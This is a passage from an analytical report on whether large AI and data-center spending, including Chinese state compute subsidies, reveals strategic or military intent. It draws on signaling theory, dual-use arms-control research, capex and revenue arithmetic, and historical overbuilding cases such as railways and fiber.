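Wasteful spending looks like an index of intent and is better evidence than what ministers say, though states can disguise it. The argument is that only a state with a purpose other than profit would pay for a project that loses money, and a state without that purpose would not lose billions to appear to have one. But states can manipulate indices as well as signals, as Jervis discussed. A government that knew its rivals were watching for idle capacity could rent its spare chips to universities for very little to make the data center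 look busy.

### Paying a price that others would refuse

Political scientists now usually call these two kinds of evidence "cheap talk" and "costly signals". *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. A sunk cost is gone whatever the leader does next, so it can persuade others only by showing how much the leader cares.

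*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a longer list that political scientist Kai Quek drew up in 2021. It adds installment costs, which a state pays later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and reducible costs, which a state pays up front and can partly recover, depending on how it acts. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which costs money now but reduces losses if war comes.

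AI chips and data center buildings are mostly sunk costs. Electricity and staff resemble installment costs, although the owner can stop paying them by closing the site. An owner who keeps paying them when customers don't appear therefore reveals more about intent than one who only built too early. Fortifying a data center against missiles would be like building a bomb shelter, because the added protection is useful only if somebody attacks.

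In another hypothetical example, a computing site costs $10 billion and will earn $6 billion from customers. A state that values the site's military capacity at $5 billion gains $1 billion by building it, while a state that cares only about revenue would lose $4 billion and doesn't build. If those are the only two kinds of state, building the site at a commercial loss reveals a military purpose. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that the two kinds of state act differently, so an observer can tell them apart.

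But another government that values national prestige at $5 billion would also build the site, and so would one that expects $11 billion in revenue, even if its forecast is badly wrong. The loss is evidence of strategic intent only if it is too large for any innocent motive to explain. Observers have to calculate that loss from the revenue the builder expected, and their own forecasts of demand are a poor substitute.

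Patell and Guest find a similar weakness in the idea that the United States could use sunk costs to reassure rivals about powerful AI. A state planning to dominate its rivals would incur those costs as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime. Rivals therefore couldn't use the costs to tell the two kinds of state apart.

Fearon's theory also fits AI spending imperfectly because it describes leaders who want to convince others of their intentions. A state with a hidden military program wants to conceal its intentions, so it has a reason to avoid visible excess spending. This lowers the chance of seeing excess when strategic intent is present. If that chance fell below the chance of seeing excess without strategic intent, excess would become weak evidence against such intent.

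The theory also assumes that the state under suspicion is doing the spending, but private companies do much of the spending on AI. Foreign observers may not separate a company's aims from its government's. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study in which Xiao found that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

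Even a correct inference about a state's intent can go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that standard signaling models assume a state's aims are fixed, but governments change their personnel and people change their minds. One government could subsidize a data center for economic growth, and its successor could give it to the army.

### States that lose money for other reasons

The American Space Shuttle was an early test of the claim that spending without a commercial justification must have another purpose. In the 1970s NASA promised that a reusable spacecraft would fly dozens of times a year and make launches cheap. Soviet analysts studied the figures, concluded that the Shuttle could not pay for itself as a civilian launcher, and suspected a military purpose. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, records Soviet fears that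 the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow or attack satellites. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the Shuttle.

The Soviet analysts were right about the economics. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and each flight cost far more than NASA had forecast. They were also partly right about the military, since the US Air Force had influenced the design and later used the Shuttle to launch secret satellites. But the Shuttle never became the weapon they feared, and it lost money largely because NASA's forecasts were wrong. The Soviet Union built its own shuttle, Buran, partly in response, and flew it once.

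Other governments have paid for technology that few customers wanted. Britain and France developed the supersonic airliner Concorde largely for prestige and to support their aircraft industries, and only 14 entered airline service. In the 1980s Japan's trade ministry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on "Fifth Generation" computers intended for AI. Companies showed little interest, and the ministry eventually offered the software for free. Neither project was cover for a weapon, but both would have looked suspicious to an observer who considered only commercial demand.

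Some losses serve no purpose. Westinghouse, the American reactor builder, misjudged its costs and went bankrupt in 2017 after several projects ran over budget. Vaynman and Volpe cite the case to show how expensive nuclear power can be. A loss is evidence of a hidden aim only if the builder accepted it knowingly, and the accounts published afterwards usually don't show whether it did.

### What makes a technology hard to read

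The difficulty of inferring intent from spending depends on the technology as well as the builder's motives. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a dual-use technology determine how hard it is for states to agree on limits to it.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by four things:

- whether the military and civilian versions look different;
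- whether developers make them in different ways;
- whether armed forces deploy them differently from civilian users;
- how quickly an owner could convert one into the other.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is. States need closer inspection to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes inspection more dangerous, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other military systems and commercial products.

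Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, from firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

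They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspection, but allowing it is too risky for them. The only arms control agreement in that cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. American and Soviet talks on freezing ballistic missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. By the early 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American analysts could then distinguish the two, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

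The two properties come from a paper about treaties that does not discuss surplus spending, but they help explain when an observer can learn from a surplus. An observer has little need to compare quantities for a battleship, because its guns show what it is for. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish but the civilian uses are few, an observer can add them up and see whether capacity exceeds the total. If civilians use such a technology everywhere, the comparison would be valuable, but nobody can add up all the uses. Each additional civilian use is also another innocent reason to build, so the false-alarm rate rises.

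Nuclear technology is the clearest case where civilian and military programs are hard to tell apart but the technology has few uses. A 1963 American intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But the fuel cycle produces only electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and Vaynman and Volpe note that this list has not grown in seven decades. Because the uses are so few, analysts could estimate Iran's civilian need.

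Because the technology is narrow, its plants are also easier to measure than data centers. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said inspectors could monitor a centrifuge plant if they had access to the perimeter of its buildings and measured the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched product and waste coming out. Inspectors at a data center could also measure the electricity, but the output is data, which has no equivalent of an enrichment level.

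Iraq fits this account poorly, because UNSCOM's comparison worked even though modern biotechnology is in the dead zone. It worked because inspectors looked at one input with a known hospital use and ignored the rest of the biotechnology industry. Chemicals complicate the account in another way. Vaynman and Volpe class them as a technology with few uses because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, although civilian industry uses chemicals almost everywhere. Civilian use matters most when interpreting a surplus, and even when a technology is very widely used, an observer may be able to estimate how much of a particular input is needed.

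### Where AI falls

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and weapon platforms. They gave trial ratings to some of the excluded technologies, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They do not count these cases as support for their theory. States have had little reason to limit such technologies, so the absence of treaties proves little.

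After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, and Allied inspectors had to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery for making weapons. About 7,000 German factories were subject to inspection, and many machines could do both jobs. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning without notice to check that factories had not switched to military production, and Germany tolerated this only because it had lost the war.

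Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They predict that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code. They also expect armed forces and businesses to build AI into so many other products that states will refuse to reveal their algorithms. This forecast comes from their theory, which treats each property as either high or low and has only five cases in the dead zone. The forecast is also about whether states can verify limits on AI, which is harder than forming a rough view of a rival's plans.

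Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on rules for behavior instead of limiting the technology itself. The effects of an attack are easier to observe than the purpose of a computer, but under such rules a state could respond only after the damage is done. They allow that distinct military uses of AI may emerge, as happened with rockets, but think that telling military systems from civilian ones would still require access to the systems' inner workings.

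## Can anyone show that AI investment exceeds what commerce justifies?

Soviet analysts could conclude from NASA's own figures that the Space Shuttle would lose money. It is harder to tell whether AI investment will. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Economists who look at the same accounts disagree about whether customers will ever pay for it all.

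Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Commentators compare the spending with at least four different things, often without saying which:

- revenue today, meaning what customers pay now;
- signed contracts, meaning what customers have committed to pay;
- forecast demand, meaning what customers can be expected to pay over the life of the chips and buildings;
- the value of a small chance at artificial general intelligence (AGI).

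Revenue today sets the lowest limit on justified spending, and a chance at AGI sets hardly any limit.

### How much revenue a year of building needs

To illustrate in round numbers what companies have to earn on their AI investment, suppose they spend $700 billion in one year, with 60 percent going to chips that last 5 years and 40 percent to buildings and power supply that last 20. Suppose also that investors want a 10 percent annual return and that operating costs such as electricity and staff take 30 percent of revenue.

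The company has to recover the price of each asset and pay a return on the money still tied up in it. For an asset that costs C and lasts n years, at a rate of return r, the level yearly payment is:

C × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

The $420 billion of chips needs about $111 billion a year, and the $280 billion of buildings and power needs about $33 billion. The total of $144 billion a year has to come out of the 70 percent of revenue left after operating costs, so revenue has to be about $205 billion a year ($144 billion divided by 0.7).

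The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Illustration as stated | $205 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | about $290 billion |
| Chips last 6 years and take 65 percent of spending | $190 billion |
| Investors accept a 5 percent return | $171 billion |
| Investors want a 15 percent return | $243 billion |
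| Operating costs take half of revenue | $287 billion |
| Revenue starts a year late | $226 billion |

The six-year row is close to how Google's parent, Alphabet, describes its own spending. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying that about 65 percent of its third-quarter technical investment went into servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years, and the rest into data centers that last between 7 and 40 years. These lives are accounting estimates. A chip may still work after six years, but if newer chips do the same job with much less electricity, its owner may have no reason to run it. Different assumptions about a chip's life can change the required revenue by about $100 billion a year, and nobody has yet owned the current generation long enough to know which assumption is right.

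Each of these figures covers a single year's capex. If companies spent $700 billion a year for five years, they would need about $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end.

### Revenue today

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Customers worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy attributes about a third of that, roughly $56 billion, to AI services. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An opinion piece, Fakti.bg's *A Financial AI Apocalypse Is Looming* (2026), puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion.

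Adding these together gives $83 billion for the quarter, or about $330 billion a year, but this counts some of the money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing, the sum includes $160 of revenue although the customer paid only $100. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $10 billion in the quarter (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026), and its suppliers include Amazon and Google. Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026), so the cloud total may already include some of Anthropic's own sales.

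Adding up company accounts instead produces other overlaps. Google Cloud's revenue of $30.7 billion includes sales of Google's AI chips to other data center operators, who record the same purchases as capex. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had data center revenue of $75.2 billion in its first fiscal quarter. Nearly all of that revenue is other companies' investment, so counting it as demand would mean using the investment to justify itself.

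Leaving out both AI developers brings the total down to about $225 billion a year, and not all of that came from customers either. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion on its $10 billion of revenue, so investors covered about half of its costs, which include cloud bills that other companies report as AI revenue. The total also omits some gains from AI. Meta and Google, for example, use AI to sell more advertising but do not report the gain as AI revenue.

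A range of $225 billion to $330 billion would cover the $205 billion a year that 2026 spending requires, but the same customers also have to pay for earlier data centers. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026), from the Turkish finance site hisse.net, gives $257 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Adding both amounts to 2026 spending gives a total of about $1.24 trillion. At the same ratio, that total would require about $360 billion a year.

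The companies have overbuilt by this baseline, even if some revenue is counted twice. The size of the gap is much less certain, because some of the spending was not for AI. For instance, about a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud division. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 is also not running yet, so it cannot have earned anything.

### Signed contracts

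The same spending looks much safer when measured against contracts. Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, has a $664 billion order backlog (Moadel, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*, 2026). CoreWeave, a smaller company that specializes in renting out AI chips, has a backlog of $132.5 billion (International Business Times, *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*, 2026). By this measure, a half-finished data center with no revenue may be behind schedule rather than unneeded.

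However, a contract's value depends on the customer's ability to pay, and a few AI developers account for much of the promised money. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

The commitments run until 2045 and, spread evenly, would cost about $47 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current annual revenue. But *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) concludes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending, and that it could struggle to meet its commitments if demand is close to saturation. A supplier with a signed Anthropic contract is therefore still relying on a forecast of what Anthropic's customers will buy.

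### Demand over the life of the assets

Forecasts are in principle the most sensible baseline, because companies build for future customers, but they vary enormously. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported in November 2026 that The Economist had estimated the AI industry will need about $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to earn a normal return on planned data centers. The same report put model developers' current revenue at about $200 billion, so revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years.

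Another published spending forecast leads to a much lower revenue requirement. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capex rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If capex grows at a steady rate and the assumptions of the illustration above hold, the spending from 2026 to 2030 would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year, half The Economist's figure.

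Estimates of future revenue are even less stable. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, after growing by about 144 percent the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at 47 percent a quarter for two years, Anthropic would take in about $1.5 trillion a year. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take in about $146 billion. Its commitments could look cautious or dangerous depending on which estimate is used, and one more quarter of accounts would not rule out either.

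Some of that revenue may also not last. Asianet Newsable points out that other developers pay to use Anthropic's models and then train their own systems on the output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, so it may deliberately give up some current customers.

Economists can also estimate what investors would have to believe for the spending to make sense. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this with data on investment and company valuations. Its scenarios imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. Even if 5 points is implausible, investors may just be too optimistic, which is an ordinary commercial mistake. The method also assumes that investors are seeking a return, so it cannot test whether some want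 something else.

### A small chance of an enormous prize

The most permissive baseline treats AI investment as an option, a payment now for the chance of a much larger gain later. Suppose ordinary business will leave the builders $200 billion short. If the same data centers also give them a 1 percent chance of gaining $20 trillion, that chance is worth $200 billion and covers the gap.

A prize of that size is conceivable. At a 10 percent cost of capital, $20 trillion equals the value of a $2 trillion annual profit that continues forever. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total labor compensation at around $50 trillion a year, so earning that profit would mean capturing about 4 percent of it.

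The probability of AGI needed to justify an investment commercially is the shortfall in ordinary returns divided by the payoff from AGI. If that payoff is $20 trillion, a $20 billion shortfall requires a probability of only 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the probability of AGI well enough to rule out numbers that small, so an observer will struggle to refute a determined defender who claims that almost any loss is commercially justified.

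Still, a builder can count only the value its own spending adds by raising its chance of winning, not the full $200 billion implied by a 1 percent chance of AGI. If a company would have a 5 percent chance without the new data center and 5.1 percent with it, the data center is worth $20 billion. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a prize ten years away is worth only 39 percent as much today, which reduces $200 billion to $77 billion. And if several developers reach AGI together, competition might pass most of the value to customers.

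Lenders have less reason than shareholders to gamble on AGI, because they receive at most interest and repayment even if the gamble succeeds. The more the builders borrow, the more they need financiers who expect ordinary revenue. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt, and *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Those lenders may simply trust the companies' older businesses to repay them, but the borrowing makes it less likely that a chance at AGI explains all of the spending.

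The option argument also makes it harder to distinguish the pursuit of profit from strategic intent. A company hoping to dominate the world economy through AGI would buy the same machines as a government hoping to dominate its rivals, and part of the $20 trillion might consist of the power that the government wants.

### A model that recommends far more spending

Some economic models imply that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a simulation in which, at the default settings, the world immediately puts about 20 percent of its output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The four American companies plan to spend about 3 percent of that in 2026.

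In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of human tasks. Output grows, and some of it goes back into AI. Since AI could take over work for which people are now paid tens of trillions of dollars a year, heavy spending to automate sooner can be worthwhile, even though the early spending produces little.

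The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that every task can be automated with enough compute, and that AI can replace people without extra equipment such as robots. It also assumes that a single planner chooses all investment to maximize a typical household's consumption. In the default version, the planner has perfect foresight. Potlogea and Ho also tested a version with a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and in which developers don't capture all the benefits of their research. Investment in the model then fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above any real figure.

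Epoch AI calls the 20 percent result unrealistic and warns against treating the model's output as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho say they are unsure why actual investment is so much lower. They still think the result should move people at least somewhat toward the view that the world is spending too little.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin argue that there is little justification for the S-shaped curve the model uses to turn computing power into automation, or for its assumption that machines already do 10 percent of jobs. The model also needs a single number for how easily any task can substitute for any other, which Benzell illustrates with trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Benzell and Fradkin both put the odds of the default forecast, 23 percent world growth in 2027, at around one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely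 unlikely. Other critics find the model too cautious because it leaves out the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software.

The model's most relevant omission is competition. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model has no market structure and no strategic behavior among AI companies. The model's optimal investment is what a benevolent planner would spend, which may be far more than a company could recover from customers. A commentary in Caixin Global similarly argues, without using the model, that private companies invest too little because AI's benefits spill over into the wider economy, and that the American stock market boom is correcting this.

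If that is right, a government could fund AI well beyond the point of private profit solely to raise its citizens' incomes. GATE does not include rival states or armies, yet its recommended spending is higher than any government has contemplated. That amount may be badly wrong, but the spillover argument does not depend on it. Spillovers give governments a civilian reason to fund projects that lose money.

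### Why companies build ahead of demand

Companies also build too much for private reasons. One is that running short can cost more than having spare capacity. Under the newsvendor model, a standard result in operations research, a company facing uncertain demand should build enough to meet all of it with probability U ÷ (U + I), where U is the profit lost on each unit of unmet demand and I is the cost of each idle unit.

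Suppose losing a customer costs a company four times as much as leaving a chip idle, because the customer may never come back. The company should then build enough to meet demand in 80 percent of possible futures, and in most of those it will have chips left over. An observer who found spare capacity would be seeing the expected result of a sound commercial plan.

Companies that fear losing the whole market have more reason to avoid running short of capacity. DeLong (2025), in *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences*, quotes an industry view that Microsoft and Amazon were "gobbling up everything" because people thought that the winner would take all. In the same discussion, a developer worries that a site suited only to training might be a shed full of obsolete chips in ten years. An outsider could easily mistake this rivalry between companies afraid of falling behind for rivalry between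 states.

Construction time makes the mismatch larger. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. If a company's demand doubles every year and a data center takes two years to build, the company has to order four times the capacity it needs today. Waiting to secure capacity is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multiyear agreements. This was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

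Capital has been easy to raise, at least for the leading companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale in history, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). The price works out at about $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 estimated two days earlier in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies that can raise money on such terms may build projects they would otherwise have postponed.

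Suppliers can add to demand by financing their own customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing capacity. In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which runs its models largely on Nvidia chips. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the investor's money comes back as revenue. The investor may still make a profit if the customer succeeds. Until then, the supplier's sales reflect its own willingness to risk money as well as what the public wants to buy.

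### Railways and fiber

Earlier infrastructure booms are a useful comparison because their builders mostly wanted profit. In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, Parliament authorized thousands of miles of new line, and companies never built about a third of it. Investment reached roughly 7 percent of national income in 1847, and by 1850 railway shares were worth less than half of their 1845 peak. American railroads repeated the pattern on a larger scale, and by the mid-1890s companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track were in receivership.

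The AI buildout is in the same range. According to Columbia Business School, finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it could average about 2.8 percent of GDP, more than the railroad boom at its peak.

Telecommunications companies overbuilt even more visibly in the late 1990s. They laid fiber-optic cable across the United States because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that executives at the carrier WorldCom helped spread. Growth at that rate would multiply traffic by more than 12 in a year, but researchers at AT&T found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Only about 3 to 5 percent of American long-distance fiber was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002.

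That figure exaggerates the waste. Digging the trench costs much more than adding strands to the cable, so carriers sensibly laid strands they did not expect to use for years. Improved equipment also let each strand carry far more data, which left more strands unused. But the financial losses were real, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, another large builder, both went bankrupt in 2002.

Later customers used much of the track and the fiber. AI builders can hope for the same with their buildings and power connections, but probably not with their chips. Fiber laid in 1999 could still carry traffic in 2010, whereas a chip installed in 2026 may be worth very little by 2031. In the illustration, chips take 60 percent of the money, which could not be recovered if demand came late.

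These cases are too few to give a false-alarm rate, and people remember them because they ended badly. But they make a very low rate hard to defend during a boom. Companies with no military program shared a mistaken forecast, so they laid far more rail and cable than customers would pay for.

Some railways did have a military purpose. Before the First World War, Russia used French loans to build lines that would bring its army to the German frontier faster. German planners could see from a map where the lines went, so they did not have to compare the cost of the lines with ticket sales to recognize their purpose.

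### The bubble debate in late 2026

Some commentators doubt that the AI boom can last. Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that companies will postpone or cancel many announced projects because lenders are losing confidence and the public has turned against data centers. He also thinks profits are unlikely to justify the outlays. *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them*, in Jared Bernstein's newsletter Econjared, argues that actual and planned spending is far ahead of plausible revenue. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warns that the damage will probably be greater the longer the surge continues.

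The builders' finances give the skeptics some support. Fitzgerald counts $62 billion of free cash flow (cash left after capex) at the four companies over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta.

However, customers are still competing for capacity. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, whereas a company with too many chips would normally cut prices to rent them out. Cloud spending was 55 percent higher than a year before, and its growth rate had risen for 12 quarters in a row.

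Shortages of data center inputs support the same conclusion. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centers competed with computer and phone makers for the same chips. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses until electricity is available. An outsider who counted those chips as idle would see a surplus, even though their owner lacks the power to run them.

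But a shortage today is weak evidence of demand in five years. Manufacturers could not make enough optical fiber in 2000, about a year before orders collapsed. In addition, some of today's customers are AI developers spending investors' money, and they would buy less if that money stopped.

High demand doesn't guarantee a good return either. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if a company's shares fall, calculates that CoreWeave earns 2 to 3 percent before tax on the capital it has invested, according to International Business Times. If he is right, CoreWeave could sell all its computing capacity, raise its prices and still earn far less than the 10 percent investors want in the illustration. Global Rift describes the boom's problem as payback, not demand, and CoreWeave's accounts fit that description.

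*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* concludes that no single test can show whether AI is a bubble, and that the risk may lie in one layer of the industry. Companies that rent out chips could fail while developers that sell models do well, or the reverse. An observer asking whether a country has overbuilt would have to answer separately for chips, buildings, power and models.

A crash would show that the builders had overestimated demand, as the fiber companies did, but it would not show what the builders had intended.

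## What do state subsidies for compute reveal?

A government can make a money-losing data center profitable for its owner by paying part of the costs. An observer who sees only the owner's accounts would miss the loss, which appears only when the government's share is included. The government's aim is harder to determine than the amount it spent, but the form of the subsidy gives some clues.

### How each subsidy changes the sum

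A hypothetical $1 billion data center, with the same split between chips and buildings and the same 10 percent return as in the earlier illustration, has capital costs of about $205 million a year. If running costs are $88 million a year, half of it for electricity, the owner needs about $293 million a year from customers. Each row of the table adds one subsidy, with terms invented for illustration.

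| Subsidy | Terms | Customers' own money needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $293 million |
| Free land | Land worth $20 million | $291 million |
| Power discount | Electricity at half price | $271 million |
| Cheap loan | Half the cost borrowed at 2 percent | $266 million |
| Grant | The state pays 20 percent of the cost | $252 million |
| Compute vouchers | The state pays 30 percent of every customer's bill | $205 million |
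| Purchase guarantee | The state buys half the capacity at full price | $147 million |

On these terms, free land changes very little, although local governments often advertise it, while vouchers and purchase guarantees change much more. A grant goes to the owner even if nobody uses the building, whereas a voucher costs the government nothing until a customer uses it. A government therefore has more reason to pay for construction if it wants capacity in reserve, and more reason to pay users if it wants businesses to adopt AI. This is only weak evidence of intent, since grants are also simpler to run and a new building attracts better publicity than a discount.

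Long-term bonds mostly change when the owner pays. If the owner borrowed the whole $1 billion at 2 percent for 40 years, the payments would be only about $37 million a year. But the chips would wear out or become outdated after 5 years, so the owner would have to buy seven more sets before the bond matured. The accounts could look healthy for several years while the project lost money.

A column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국, 국토 전체를 하나의 슈퍼 컴퓨팅 노드로* (2026), counts 1.15 trillion yuan of "technology innovation" bonds issued in China between January and early August 2026, with an average interest rate of 1.93 percent and maturities of up to 40 years. Only some of that money went into computing. The low rate is also less of a subsidy than it looks, because Chinese interest rates are low for most borrowers. The subsidy is the difference between what a company pays and what it would have paid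 without the state's help, and outsiders usually have to guess the second figure.

### The ordinary economic case

The standard economic reason for subsidizing a technology is that it has spillovers, which are benefits to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and earns its developer $80 million, while other companies gain $50 million by learning from the results. No company would pay for the project, even though it would make the country $30 million better off. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would make it profitable for the developer.

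Spillovers from research seem to be large. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found in 2013 that research by American companies returned about 55 percent a year to society and 21 percent to the companies.

The spillover argument for subsidies is weaker for data centers than for research. A company that rents a chip for an hour pays for the hour, and nobody else can use the chip during that time. The spillover comes from what the customer discovers or shares, which is a stronger reason to subsidize compute for a university than another building for a cloud company. Companies racing for the same customers may also invest more in total than society would want, because part of the winner's profit comes at the expense of its rivals.

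Officials often defend state spending on compute as economic stimulus. CCTV Finance's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, compares China's computing network to high-speed rail and 5G. It credits the network with a strong "multiplier effect", because building it creates work for suppliers and helps related industries upgrade. But creating work for suppliers is a reason to spend on almost anything during a slowdown, so it doesn't explain why a government would choose data centers.

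### China's two figures

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend $295 billion on data centers over five years. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* gives the amount as about 2 trillion yuan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that state telecom operators such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centers, and that Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80 percent of the technology.

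The money would come mainly from state investment funds and sovereign debt, including special government bonds that typically run for more than 10 years. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. Planners hoped to join the country's scattered centers into one network by 2028. The total could reach at least $735 billion if the power grid is included. The sources stressed that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

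The second figure, which is twice as large, comes from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) converts this to $589 billion and adds that companies would do most of the investing.

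The 4 trillion yuan figure is a forecast, and no ministry has put it in a budget. In Chinese reports of the briefing, including National Business Daily's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), the spokesman attributes it to calculations by unnamed "relevant institutions". Xinhua's English version omits this attribution. Four weeks later, CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026) omitted it too, and said the commission had "made clear" that the investment would come.

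The NDRC did not say how its figure relates to the plan Bloomberg described. The simplest guess is that 2 trillion yuan is the state-led part and 4 trillion is the total. The descriptions of the funding are compatible with this. Chinese officials count state-owned operators as companies, so "mainly sovereign debt" and "mainly companies" could describe the same project, with the state borrowing and its telecom operators building.

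The amounts neither confirm the guess nor rule it out. Bloomberg's figure excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose combined capex in the second quarter of 2026 was about 120 billion yuan. Five years at that rate would come to 2.4 trillion yuan, close to the gap between the two figures. But *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that China's big technology companies will together spend $118 billion in 2026, and five years at that rate would account for the whole 4 trillion yuan. The comparison is rough because some of their spending goes abroad or on other things. It would be a mistake to add the two figures together, or to treat the second as proof that China doubled its program in a month.

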